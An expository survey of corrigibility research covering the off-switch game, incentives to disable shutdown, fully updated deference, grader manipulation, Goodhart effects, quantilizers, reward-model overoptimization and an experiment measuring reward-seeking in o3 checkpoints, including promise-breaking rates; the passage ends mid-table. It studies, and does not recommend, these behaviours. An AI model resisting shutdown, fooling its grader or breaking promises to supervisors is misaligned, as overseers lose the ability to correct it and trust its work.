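AIXI receives its rewards as numbers and doesn't have to work out what anyone wants. Another approach is to build a robot that tries to do what a person values without knowing exactly what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small model to examine whether such a robot would let the person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist. Stuart Russell, one of the co-authors, gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it is switched off. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

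The robot is considering a single action whose value to the person is $U$. The person knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

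A rational person allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $U$ in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. That is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The left-hand side is the value of waiting, and the right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options. If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

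Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. Waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, because the person stops the robot in the bad case. The robot therefore waits even though it is 80% sure that the action is good.

### A person who makes mistakes

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

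$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20\,e = 8 - 12e.$$

This falls below 4 once $e$ exceeds one third, and the robot then acts without asking. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

The robot becomes less tolerant of mistakes as it becomes more confident:

| Probability that $U$ is +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Error rate above which the robot stops asking |
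|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is certain of $U$ has no reason to defer to a human who might make a mistake. Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that doesn't know what people want is of little use to them.

Real people don't make every mistake equally often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a person who errs less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any pattern of human error and any beliefs about $U$, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

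The game also assumes that asking does not lower the payoff. In the table, the robot stops asking a perfect person if the question lowers the payoff by more than 4 at 80% confidence, or by more than 0.2 at 99%. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined this assumption along with those of a rational person and a single round, and found that minor changes to them can produce a robot that resists correction. (The game belongs to a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, whose models are also called assistance games.) Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since a robot that nearly always defers might still avoid the worst outcomes.

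### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the programmers have mistakenly typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54 and prefers it whatever the person says. Because the robot assumes that people occasionally make mistakes, it treats an order to stop as one.

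In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. The average loss from these cases is 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in all the others, so no set of instructions gives a positive result. Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty robot ignores it.

Carey's example doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the robot has correct beliefs. The discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the obvious reply that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and notes that researchers did not abandon the framework over this. That is a good defence of a method for learning what people want, but a weak defence of an off switch, which people want largely in case something else has gone wrong.

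If the programmers force the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person in Carey's example can get 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can avoid the place where the switch works will do so. The programmers could try to make it indifferent to shutdown by giving it the reward it would have received if it had kept running. This works if avoiding the switch is slightly worse for the robot, but fails if it brings a small gain, such as spare parts from the switch. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can verify and that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thought such a design feasible but did not provide one.

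### A robot with nothing left to learn

In the game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 6.8. If the robot can disable the switch, watch the person for a week and then judge the action with 95% accuracy, this plan is worth $8 - 12 \times 0.05 = 7.4$, so the robot prefers it to waiting.

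Yudkowsky and others at MIRI made this into a general objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer only while people can tell it something it couldn't learn as well another way. Once it has learned all it can, that reason is gone. A robot that can foresee this also has a reason to protect itself now.

If $U$ is what the person values, the objection isn't alarming, since the person also gets 7.4 instead of 6.8. It becomes serious when the robot has misunderstood human values in a way that evidence can't correct. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that thinks people can only want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When they rush to switch it off, it concludes that it has probably picked the wrong colour or the wrong item. By the AI's own standard, letting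 them take over might be better than guessing, but it would be better still to resist, find out which of the three is correct and fill the universe with that.

Russell answered that the AI in this example begins by giving every other human goal a probability of zero, which no sensible designer would have it do. No number of protests can raise a probability of zero. If the AI instead gave the human's actual goal a one-in-a-million chance, and each protest were ten times as likely if that were the goal as if it weren't, the odds would be about even after six protests.

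Russell also argued that the off-switch theorem covers the robot's plan to keep observing. Unless the robot is sure the plan is harmless, it should announce it and let people object. If the AI's final idea of human values is only slightly wrong, so that people get 99.9% of the possible benefit, that is probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth the effort, not when it is certain. He expects every learning rule we can currently write to end up far from human values at that point. A perfect rule would produce a good AI, but not one that people could switch off. If the programmers had left out a line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it later.

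Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's condition is easy to meet in principle, since the universal prior gives some weight to every computable theory of human values, but nobody can compute that prior. The AI also needs a correct account of how people's values affect their behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if every action that is best for the person's true goal is also best for some other goal, seeing one such action can't make the AI certain of the true goal, even if the person is perfectly rational.

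Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty about values doesn't protect against a bad theory of values. It doesn't show that every practical theory would be bad. In his replies, Russell defends the hope of finding a good enough theory, but he doesn't explain how people would stop the AI if that hope failed.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the rational person and the shared goals but let each side have private information. In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

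| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person knows only the version. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the person agrees. The average result is 1. A better plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4$, which is the best they can do. Under this plan the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, and both do better than if it always asked.

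If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, always asking would be worth 2. If the message got through with probability $q$, always asking would be worth $1 + q$, which is more than 7/4 when $q$ is above 3/4. So in this example, a small gap in the person's knowledge does not remove the incentive to defer.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions. Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks a person who can see only the first digit. If the person can see the full version number, the best plan is to run one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. Making the assistant less informed, or giving it a limited way to send messages, can also make it ask less.

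In these examples, bypassing the person raises the payoff that the person and the AI both want. This is a problem only if that payoff leaves out something people care about, such as staying in control. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples.

### Rewarding the robot for waiting

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) bases deference on the robot's reward rather than on uncertainty. The reward has five parts, in order of priority: waiting for permission, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The first part is +1 if the robot waits and −1 if it acts without permission or switches itself off. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to wait. In the example with +10 and −20, acting without permission can gain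 at most 10 on the task, so any penalty above 10 makes the robot wait if we ignore the middle three parts.

This works no matter how irrational the person is or what each side knows. Nayebi proves it exactly for a single round, and another version of the work calls it the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The proof is correct, but the result is less surprising than that description suggests, because the robot waits when its reward for waiting outweighs everything else, and so it would also wait for the toddler.

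Waiting also doesn't guarantee a good result. With an error rate of 80%, waiting is worth $8 - 9.6 = -1.6$, so people would be better off without the robot, however obedient it is. To show that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume that they press the switch whenever what they know suggests that the action would do harm. The argument therefore still assumes a rational person, but now to show that people benefit rather than that the robot defers.

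Nayebi keeps the list of safety values short because the communication needed for people and AIs to agree on a set of values can grow in proportion to the number of values, even if everyone has unlimited computing power. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), also by Nayebi, proves this result.

The result for many rounds is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to be larger than

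$$\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight that the robot gives to the next round compared with this one, and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest possible task reward. But the smallest margin is at most the fourth safety weight, which is less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. The simulated robots trained with trust regions used 0.99.

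The theorems allow for learned rewards that are slightly wrong, and the bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to the error. However, the error must be small in every possible history, while training usually makes errors small on average. An error like Carey's wrong sign would be far too large. Nayebi has still made the problem smaller, since checking that a robot rewards waiting should be easier than checking that it understands everything people value.

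Critics have raised two other objections. The first is that a robot that ranks its goals strictly and plans far ahead might spend all its effort on tiny improvements to the top goal. Nayebi replied that the safety goals apply only to the robot's next step, so waiting fully satisfies the top goal and leaves the robot free to pursue the rest. One critic accepted the mathematics but doubted that anyone could train a real AI to consider safety only one step ahead. The second objection, from another critic, is that no goal near the top of the list forbids killing everyone. Nayebi said that the rule against irreversible effects covers this, but the critic thought that rule was ranked too low.

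*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) looks for a way to turn an ordinary goal into one that gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. Removing this incentive also matters during training, when an AI that has only partly learned its goal may have a reason to resist learning the rest.

### Gradual changes and reversals

The value of waiting falls gradually as human error rises. In the original example, it drops by 0.12 for each extra percentage point of error, and the robot keeps asking until the error rate reaches one third. Designers who can measure how often people err therefore know how close they are to that limit. But they also need to measure the robot's confidence, because when the robot is 99% confident, a person who is wrong one time in 40 is no longer worth asking.

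Private information is harder to manage. A small information gap may do no harm, as in the file example, but designers can't assume that giving people more information will make an AI defer more. They would have to work out the effect for each system, and Garber and colleagues show that finding the best plan can be computationally very hard.

One wrong sign in the robot's model of human values, or a prior that excludes the truth, can make it ignore the off switch, and a more rational person wouldn't help. Not every mistake has this effect. A robot that overestimates $U$ by 1 in both cases values acting at 5 and waiting at 8.8, so it still waits. The problem is worse when the robot can learn about people in other ways, because then it doesn't even need them for information. A defender of the game can answer the toddler example by measuring how often adults make mistakes, but answering Carey's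 example requires a safeguard that works when the robot's beliefs are wrong, and the off-switch theorem doesn't provide one.

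## Searching all plans for the one a grader likes best

The robot in the off-switch game considers a single action, so it goes wrong only if it misjudges that action. An agent that compares many actions is more likely to go wrong, because the action it rates highest is often one that it overrates.

The extreme case is an agent that goes through every possible plan, predicts what each would lead to, and carries out the one that its grader scores highest:

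$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P}\, g(p).$$

Here $P$ is the set of all plans and $g(p)$ is the grader's score for plan $p$. With 10 possible actions at each of 100 steps there are $10^{100}$ plans, so nobody could run this search. Theorists use it anyway (AIXI is one example) because it captures the sensible idea that considering one more option can't hurt, since you can always turn it down.

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that an extra option can do a great deal of harm if it fools the grader. Suppose we want an AI to make diamonds, and the grader is a group of simulated people with enhanced abilities who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce, then write down the number. One of the many possible plans will contain commands that confuse or manipulate the people studying it until they write down an enormous number. The agent picks that plan, whether or not it makes any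 diamonds. The agent doesn't have to tamper with anything physical, because the grader can be a purely mathematical function and still give its highest score to the plan that misleads it most.

Wei Dai replied that a careful grader would spend the first 4,999 years improving its own judgement, and would return an error if it still wasn't sure it could look at the plan safely. Turner answered that this works only if the procedure never fails on any input. But he accepted Evan Hubinger's point that a grader can't be fooled if it gives 1 to one particular plan and 0 to all others. The counterexample therefore applies only to plans that people couldn't have specified themselves, which are the only plans for which anybody would want such an agent.

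### How a search selects errors

A plan's score is $V + X$, where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is the grader's error. If all plans are equally good, the search picks the one with the largest error. When errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the largest of 10 averages about 1.5, and the largest of a million about 4.9. The winning plan therefore scores higher the more plans the agent searches, even though it is no better than the rest.

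If plans differ in value, part of the gain is real. The table assumes that value and error are independent and both standard normal.

| Plans compared | Average largest error if all plans are equally good | Average score of the winner if values vary | Average true value of that winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Value and error have the same distribution, so on average they contribute equally to a high score, and half of the apparent gain is real. If errors varied three times as much as values, only a tenth would be real. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The winning plan is worse than it looks, but a longer search still finds better plans.

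That changes if large errors are more common. Under a normal distribution, they become rare so quickly that fewer than 1% of the errors above 4 are also above 5. A very high score therefore nearly always combines some value with some error, since an extreme amount of either is so unlikely. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme errors are common enough that a single one is the most likely way to get a very high score.

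Suppose values are still standard normal, but the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ of at least 1. Among ten plans, the largest error is typically about 4, so values still influence the choice. Among a million plans, the largest error is typically about 1,200 and exceeds the next largest by hundreds, while nearly all values lie between −5 and 5. The search then almost always picks the plan with the largest error, and on average that plan is about as valuable as one chosen at random.

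Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They model optimization as choosing among the plans that score at least $t$, and assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent. There are three further conditions:

- $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is subexponential. Roughly, if two independent errors add up to a very large number, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
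- Extreme values are much rarer than extreme errors. For some $p > 1$, the ratio $t^p \Pr(V>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to 0 as $t$ grows.

Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V],$$

so extreme selection achieves nothing. They also prove a more hopeful result. If $\Pr(X>t+1)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to 0, as it does for normal errors, and $V$ has a finite mean but no upper limit, the expected value of the selected plans grows without limit.

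The independence assumption is the weak point in both results. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the post that Kwa and colleagues' paper grew out of, points out that selection can't do worse than random choice as long as independence holds. A technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, constructs a grader whose errors average zero at every level of true value but whose highest-scoring plans are worse than random ones. Kwa and colleagues give a simpler case in which only middling plans have any error. Those plans get nearly all of the highest scores, so even a very long search ends with a middling plan.

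A reviewer of the post thought independence was implausible in the cases that matter. Smiles are usually a good sign that people are happy, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The criticism is fair, because the plan in Turner's counterexample scores well through its effect on the grader, which is nothing like random noise. The theorem shows how much depends on the most extreme errors, but it can't be used to determine how dangerous a particular grader is.

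### The dispute over Turner's argument

Turner concluded that nobody should build an agent whose goal is to get high scores from a grader, and was about 95% confident that people won't manage to train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence.

Turner describes the alternative with a story about a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can raise him to be *evaluation-child*, who wants to do whatever she would rate as hard work, or *value-child*, who wants to work hard. The two behave alike until evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. He then works a little less and spends more time there. As he gets smarter, he finds better tricks, until his ratings have nothing to do with work. Value-child can also make mistakes, but he doesn't search for them.

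The argument is about what the trained agent is trying to do. Turner doesn't object to rewarding a robot during training whenever it touches a diamond. But the argument would rule out iterated amplification if the trained AI's goal were to get its overseer's approval. The Alignment Research Center wanted to train a reporter that would honestly say whether the diamond is safe. The argument would also rule out an agent that searches for plans after which such a reporter would say that it is.

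Turner also thought that exhaustive search was a poor model of intelligent behaviour. People usually consider two or three plans, and most of their skill lies in which plans they think of. An agent that could reflect on its own methods would notice that searching every plan was bound to produce one that fooled it, and would use another method.

Christiano took this as advice not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans. He said that might be fine if planning turned out not to be useful, or if everyone could be persuaded to avoid it. Otherwise, he argued, someone has to work out how to keep the benefits of planning without the danger. Turner replied that the criticism was of a particular design, not planning in general, but admitted to having no way to get the benefits of search without the risks.

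Dai argued that a developer who gives up maximizing may lose to one who doesn't. Turner thought the reverse, because an agent that searches everything wastes effort defending its grader against its own search. Dai also doubted that a limited search is safe, because people consider few plans yet still fall for scams, join cults and invent destructive ideologies. Turner answered that in most such cases somebody else had designed the idea to win converts. Dai thought many of these ideas came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves, and Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than expected. An AI as capable as a whole society may have to search as much as a society does, and would then have as many chances to come across a dangerous idea.

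Rohin Shah objected that Turner had compared a flawed grader with correctly instilled values. A perfectly instilled goal is as unrealistic as a perfect overseer. Suppose developers reward a plan during training that produces pictures of diamonds, because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds. The AI may come to value pictures of diamonds, and a capable AI will pursue them just as effectively as evaluation-child pursues ratings. Or the mother might get an almost-value-child, who loves a challenge and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Shah asked for a failure story about grader-optimizers that had no counterpart for agents with directly instilled values.

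Turner answered that values can be somewhat wrong without disaster. A person's love for their mother can change in many small ways and still be love, whereas one badly overrated plan among $10^{100}$ is enough to ruin an exhaustive search. Shah replied that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't find the grader's errors.

Turner and Shah never settled the matter, partly because they couldn't agree on what a grader-optimizer is. Turner sketched an agent with a direct interest in diamonds. The agent proposed changes to its plan, predicted the results and kept the changes that its diamond-detecting part favored. Shah thought this looked like an agent optimizing a grader's output. Turner tried several definitions and admitted he was still somewhat confused about where to draw the line.

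Shah was right that if we relax the assumption of a perfect grader in one design, we have to relax the assumption of perfectly instilled values in the other. But Turner had found a real difference in how hard each agent searches for errors. If errors are normally distributed, an agent that compares three plans can expect the largest error to be about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 4.9 for an agent that compares a million. Shah replied that the three plans aren't random, so it matters where they came from. If training rewarded whatever a grader liked, it may already have selected for the grader's errors before the agent considered any plans.

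The counterexample therefore shows that searching all plans with a fallible grader fails, though nobody could run such a search anyway. It doesn't show that every use of a grader fails.

### Quantilizers

One answer to Christiano's question is to limit how strongly the agent selects for high scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced such a method, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, using the example of an AI that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans that people trust, such as the strategies that human traders use. It ranks them by score, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the best.

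If the base distribution gives plan $p$ the probability $\gamma(p)$, the quantilizer's probability $Q(p)$ is at most $\gamma(p)/q$. So for any measure of harm $c(p)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_p Q(p)\,c(p) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_p \gamma(p)\,c(p).$$

If one strategy in a million causes a crash and $q$ is 0.001, the risk of a crash is at most one in a thousand, and it gets that high only if every crash-causing strategy is in the top thousandth. This bound holds however bad the grader's errors are, and the designers don't have to write down what counts as harm. It keeps an average-case guarantee meaningful because it limits how far optimization can shift the distribution $D$.

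The quantilizer gives up some performance for safety. In the example with equal normal distributions, a plan from the top thousandth has a true value of about 2.4 on average, while the best of a million has 3.4. With heavy-tailed errors, the quantilizer might do no worse than the full search, because searching further would add little true value.

The bound also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the base distribution is as safe as people think it is. Checking that only one plan in a million is catastrophic is hard for the same reason that estimating any rare failure is hard. The second is that a plan does the same harm whoever carries it out. But a trading strategy that is safe for one person may cause a crash if thousands of copies of an AI use it at once.

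The bound also covers only a single choice. If a quantilizer makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a one in a thousand risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The designers could treat the whole sequence as one plan, but they would then need a trusted distribution over such sequences.

Turner asked which base distribution and which $q$ a quantilizer should use. If the base distribution makes all plans equally likely, hardly any of them make diamonds, and those that do might work by building another dangerous AI. Human behaviour is a safer base, but a quantilizer that imitates people can't easily find a plan that no person would think of. The method therefore works better for tasks that skilled people can already do fairly well than for those where exhaustive search is tempting.

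### A looser limit

Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. This limits the change on average, but a rare answer can still become far more likely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet are no more useful than the original.

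For example, suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$. An error above a million then has probability $10^{-18}$. A model that produces an answer with an error that large once in 100,000 times raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.0003, even though it has made those answers 10 trillion times as likely. A quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ could make them at most 1,000 times as likely.

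Kwa and colleagues tested reward models, the learned graders used in training on human feedback, and these seem better behaved. When one of them scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores were roughly normal. If errors were also independent of value, more optimization should keep helping. In experiments it often doesn't, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the errors do depend on value.

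### What happens to learned graders

The classic experiment is by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimized against the imitations. The true reward, meaning the fixed model's score, rose at first and then fell. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), gives their formula for the gain as

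$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, the gain peaks at 1.4 when $d$ is about 2.7, and has disappeared by the time $d$ reaches 7.4. The later study found that the formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

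The curve doesn't have to look like this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly and no amount of optimization will exploit it. The result depends on whether optimization favours the answers that the grader overrates. The same paper describes a prompt change that raised the measured match between a model's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no better at finding defects.

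More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model, then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. Their explanation, which is close to the table above, is that optimization amounts to picking the largest of many normal variables, and the comparisons limit how well anyone can tell which is largest. They recommend letting the KL divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

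A grader that does well on a fixed test may still do badly when used to train a model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that AI judges preferred, then rated the stories with a larger reference judge. In one run, the rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual chess-style scale, a drop of 300 means that the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons. By the same step, a writer trained with a judge that had no extra training was rated higher, at 542.

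Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but judges that answered at once produced better writing models in seven of eight settings, according to the reference judge. Training with an unfinished judge that had 79.2% accuracy also worked better than training with a later version that had 82.3%. With a reasoning judge, the largest writing model reached its best rating at about step 130, the second largest at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run. This fits the worry that more capable models exploit a grader sooner, though Raychev and colleagues say they didn't identify the cause.

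The reference judge is also a model, trained on votes on Reddit stories, so it may have blind spots too. When a different AI judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from the quick judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of the settings where the quick judge had done better, 94% of the stories written by the model trained with it began with the same line.

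## Reward-seeking: a failure story tested on trained models

A model that writes stories can learn an opening line its judge overrates without knowing that it has a judge. A more worrying possibility is a model that knows about its grader and sets out to please it. The failure story has four steps:

1. Developers reward a model when a grader approves of its work.
2. The model learns that there is a grader and roughly what it rewards.
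3. Working out what the grader wants earns at least as much reward as trying to do the task well, and more whenever the grader is mistaken. Training therefore strengthens the habit.
4. The model does good work only while it expects the grader to reward good work. If it can fool the grader, or thinks nobody is grading, it may do something else.

Researchers call such a model a reward-seeker. The extreme case is wireheading, where the model seizes the reward signal itself. Demski claimed only that feedback can't rule this out. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* adds that a plan relying on the AI to wirehead would be about as hopeless as one relying on it not to, because a breaker could ask what happens if the AI doesn't wirehead. Many different models fit the same feedback, so the question is which of them training tends to produce.

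### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that reward shapes a network but does not normally become the network's main goal. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognizing rubbish and grasping it. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason why the robot would want to press it, since thoughts about the button never led to a reward and so training never strengthened them. A robot that cares about tidying can also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor.

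The usual counterargument is that training selects for high reward and so produces agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things equally. Evolution selected for the spread of genes but didn't produce people who care mainly about spreading them.

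Textbooks do contain theorems showing that some learning algorithms converge to the policy that earns the most reward. Turner pointed out that such an algorithm would send you across the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. Real learners don't explore thoroughly enough to find that policy, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

The essay has important qualifications. Turner expected agents to have weaker, secondary values about reward, and a 2023 note limits the argument to a family of training methods that includes PPO. Turner also hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, and thought that a wide range of tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking. Developers now start from pretrained language models and train them on a wide range of tasks.

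### Would training favour a model of itself?

Turner and Demski argued about this in the discussion of *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Turner imagined a pretrained network rewarded for approaching a diamond. It would contain general information about training but probably no detailed model of its own. If the first updates strengthened its concept of a diamond, diamond-seeking would soon earn the available reward. Gradient descent would then have little to correct, and a circuit that pursued reward for its own sake would never develop.

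Demski found this plausible for small networks. But a large network contains so many smaller ones that some might, by chance, model the training process from the start. Both kinds of circuit would then be present, and training would have to favour the right one.

Turner expected simplicity to do this. Gradient descent moves in the direction of fastest improvement, so it would first build on simple features, such as edge detectors in vision, and these would influence what the network learned next. Turner accepted that the agent might eventually model its training and perhaps deceive people, but not right away.

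Demski doubted that simplicity helps. The shortest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well model the universe, including the training process. A small circuit that performs a complex task also has to model the world in some depth, because it is too small to store a table of answers. Demski said that a measure of simplicity known to exclude models of the training process would basically solve the problem of AIs that hide their goals, but that nobody had found one despite trying.

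Turner also objected that Demski's argument proves too much, since it applies to every training signal and would mean that none is safe. One commenter accepted that conclusion. Demski expected that training would have to examine the inside of a network as well as its outputs.

They also disagreed about an agent that values both diamonds and reward. Turner thought this could be acceptable. Demski answered that it depends on how the agent combines its values. Suppose it gives diamonds a weight of 0.51 and reward a weight of 0.49. One plan scores 2 on diamonds and 1 on reward, and another scores 1 on diamonds and 2 on reward. The weighted totals are 1.51 and 1.49, so an agent that maximizes the total always picks the first plan. If the weights were swapped, it would always pick the second, which favors reward. An agent that bargained between its values would toss a coin, but Demski saw no reason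 to expect training to produce one by default.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believe about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, began with harmless choices of coding style, such as two ways of building a list in Python.

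They trained one copy of a model on invented memos, news articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards style $f$ and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

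If the first copy uses the style 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents describe what each party likes but not how AI systems behave, so they give the model no AI behaviour to imitate.

The second party is necessary because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. A statement in the prompt would be easier than thousands of documents, but a model may disbelieve it or take it for a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

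To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which party a model had been trained to please. It did worst with the user-pleasing model, which slightly favoured the grader over users on three of four tests, perhaps because the model they started from already tended to favour the grader.

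They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. Later versions absorbing the documents better probably doesn't explain this, because the other gaps should then have grown too. The growth was clear on short Python problems and weaker or mixed on some longer tasks.

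The most important test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a file-editing tool, but then couldn't finish its task without the tool. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

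| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
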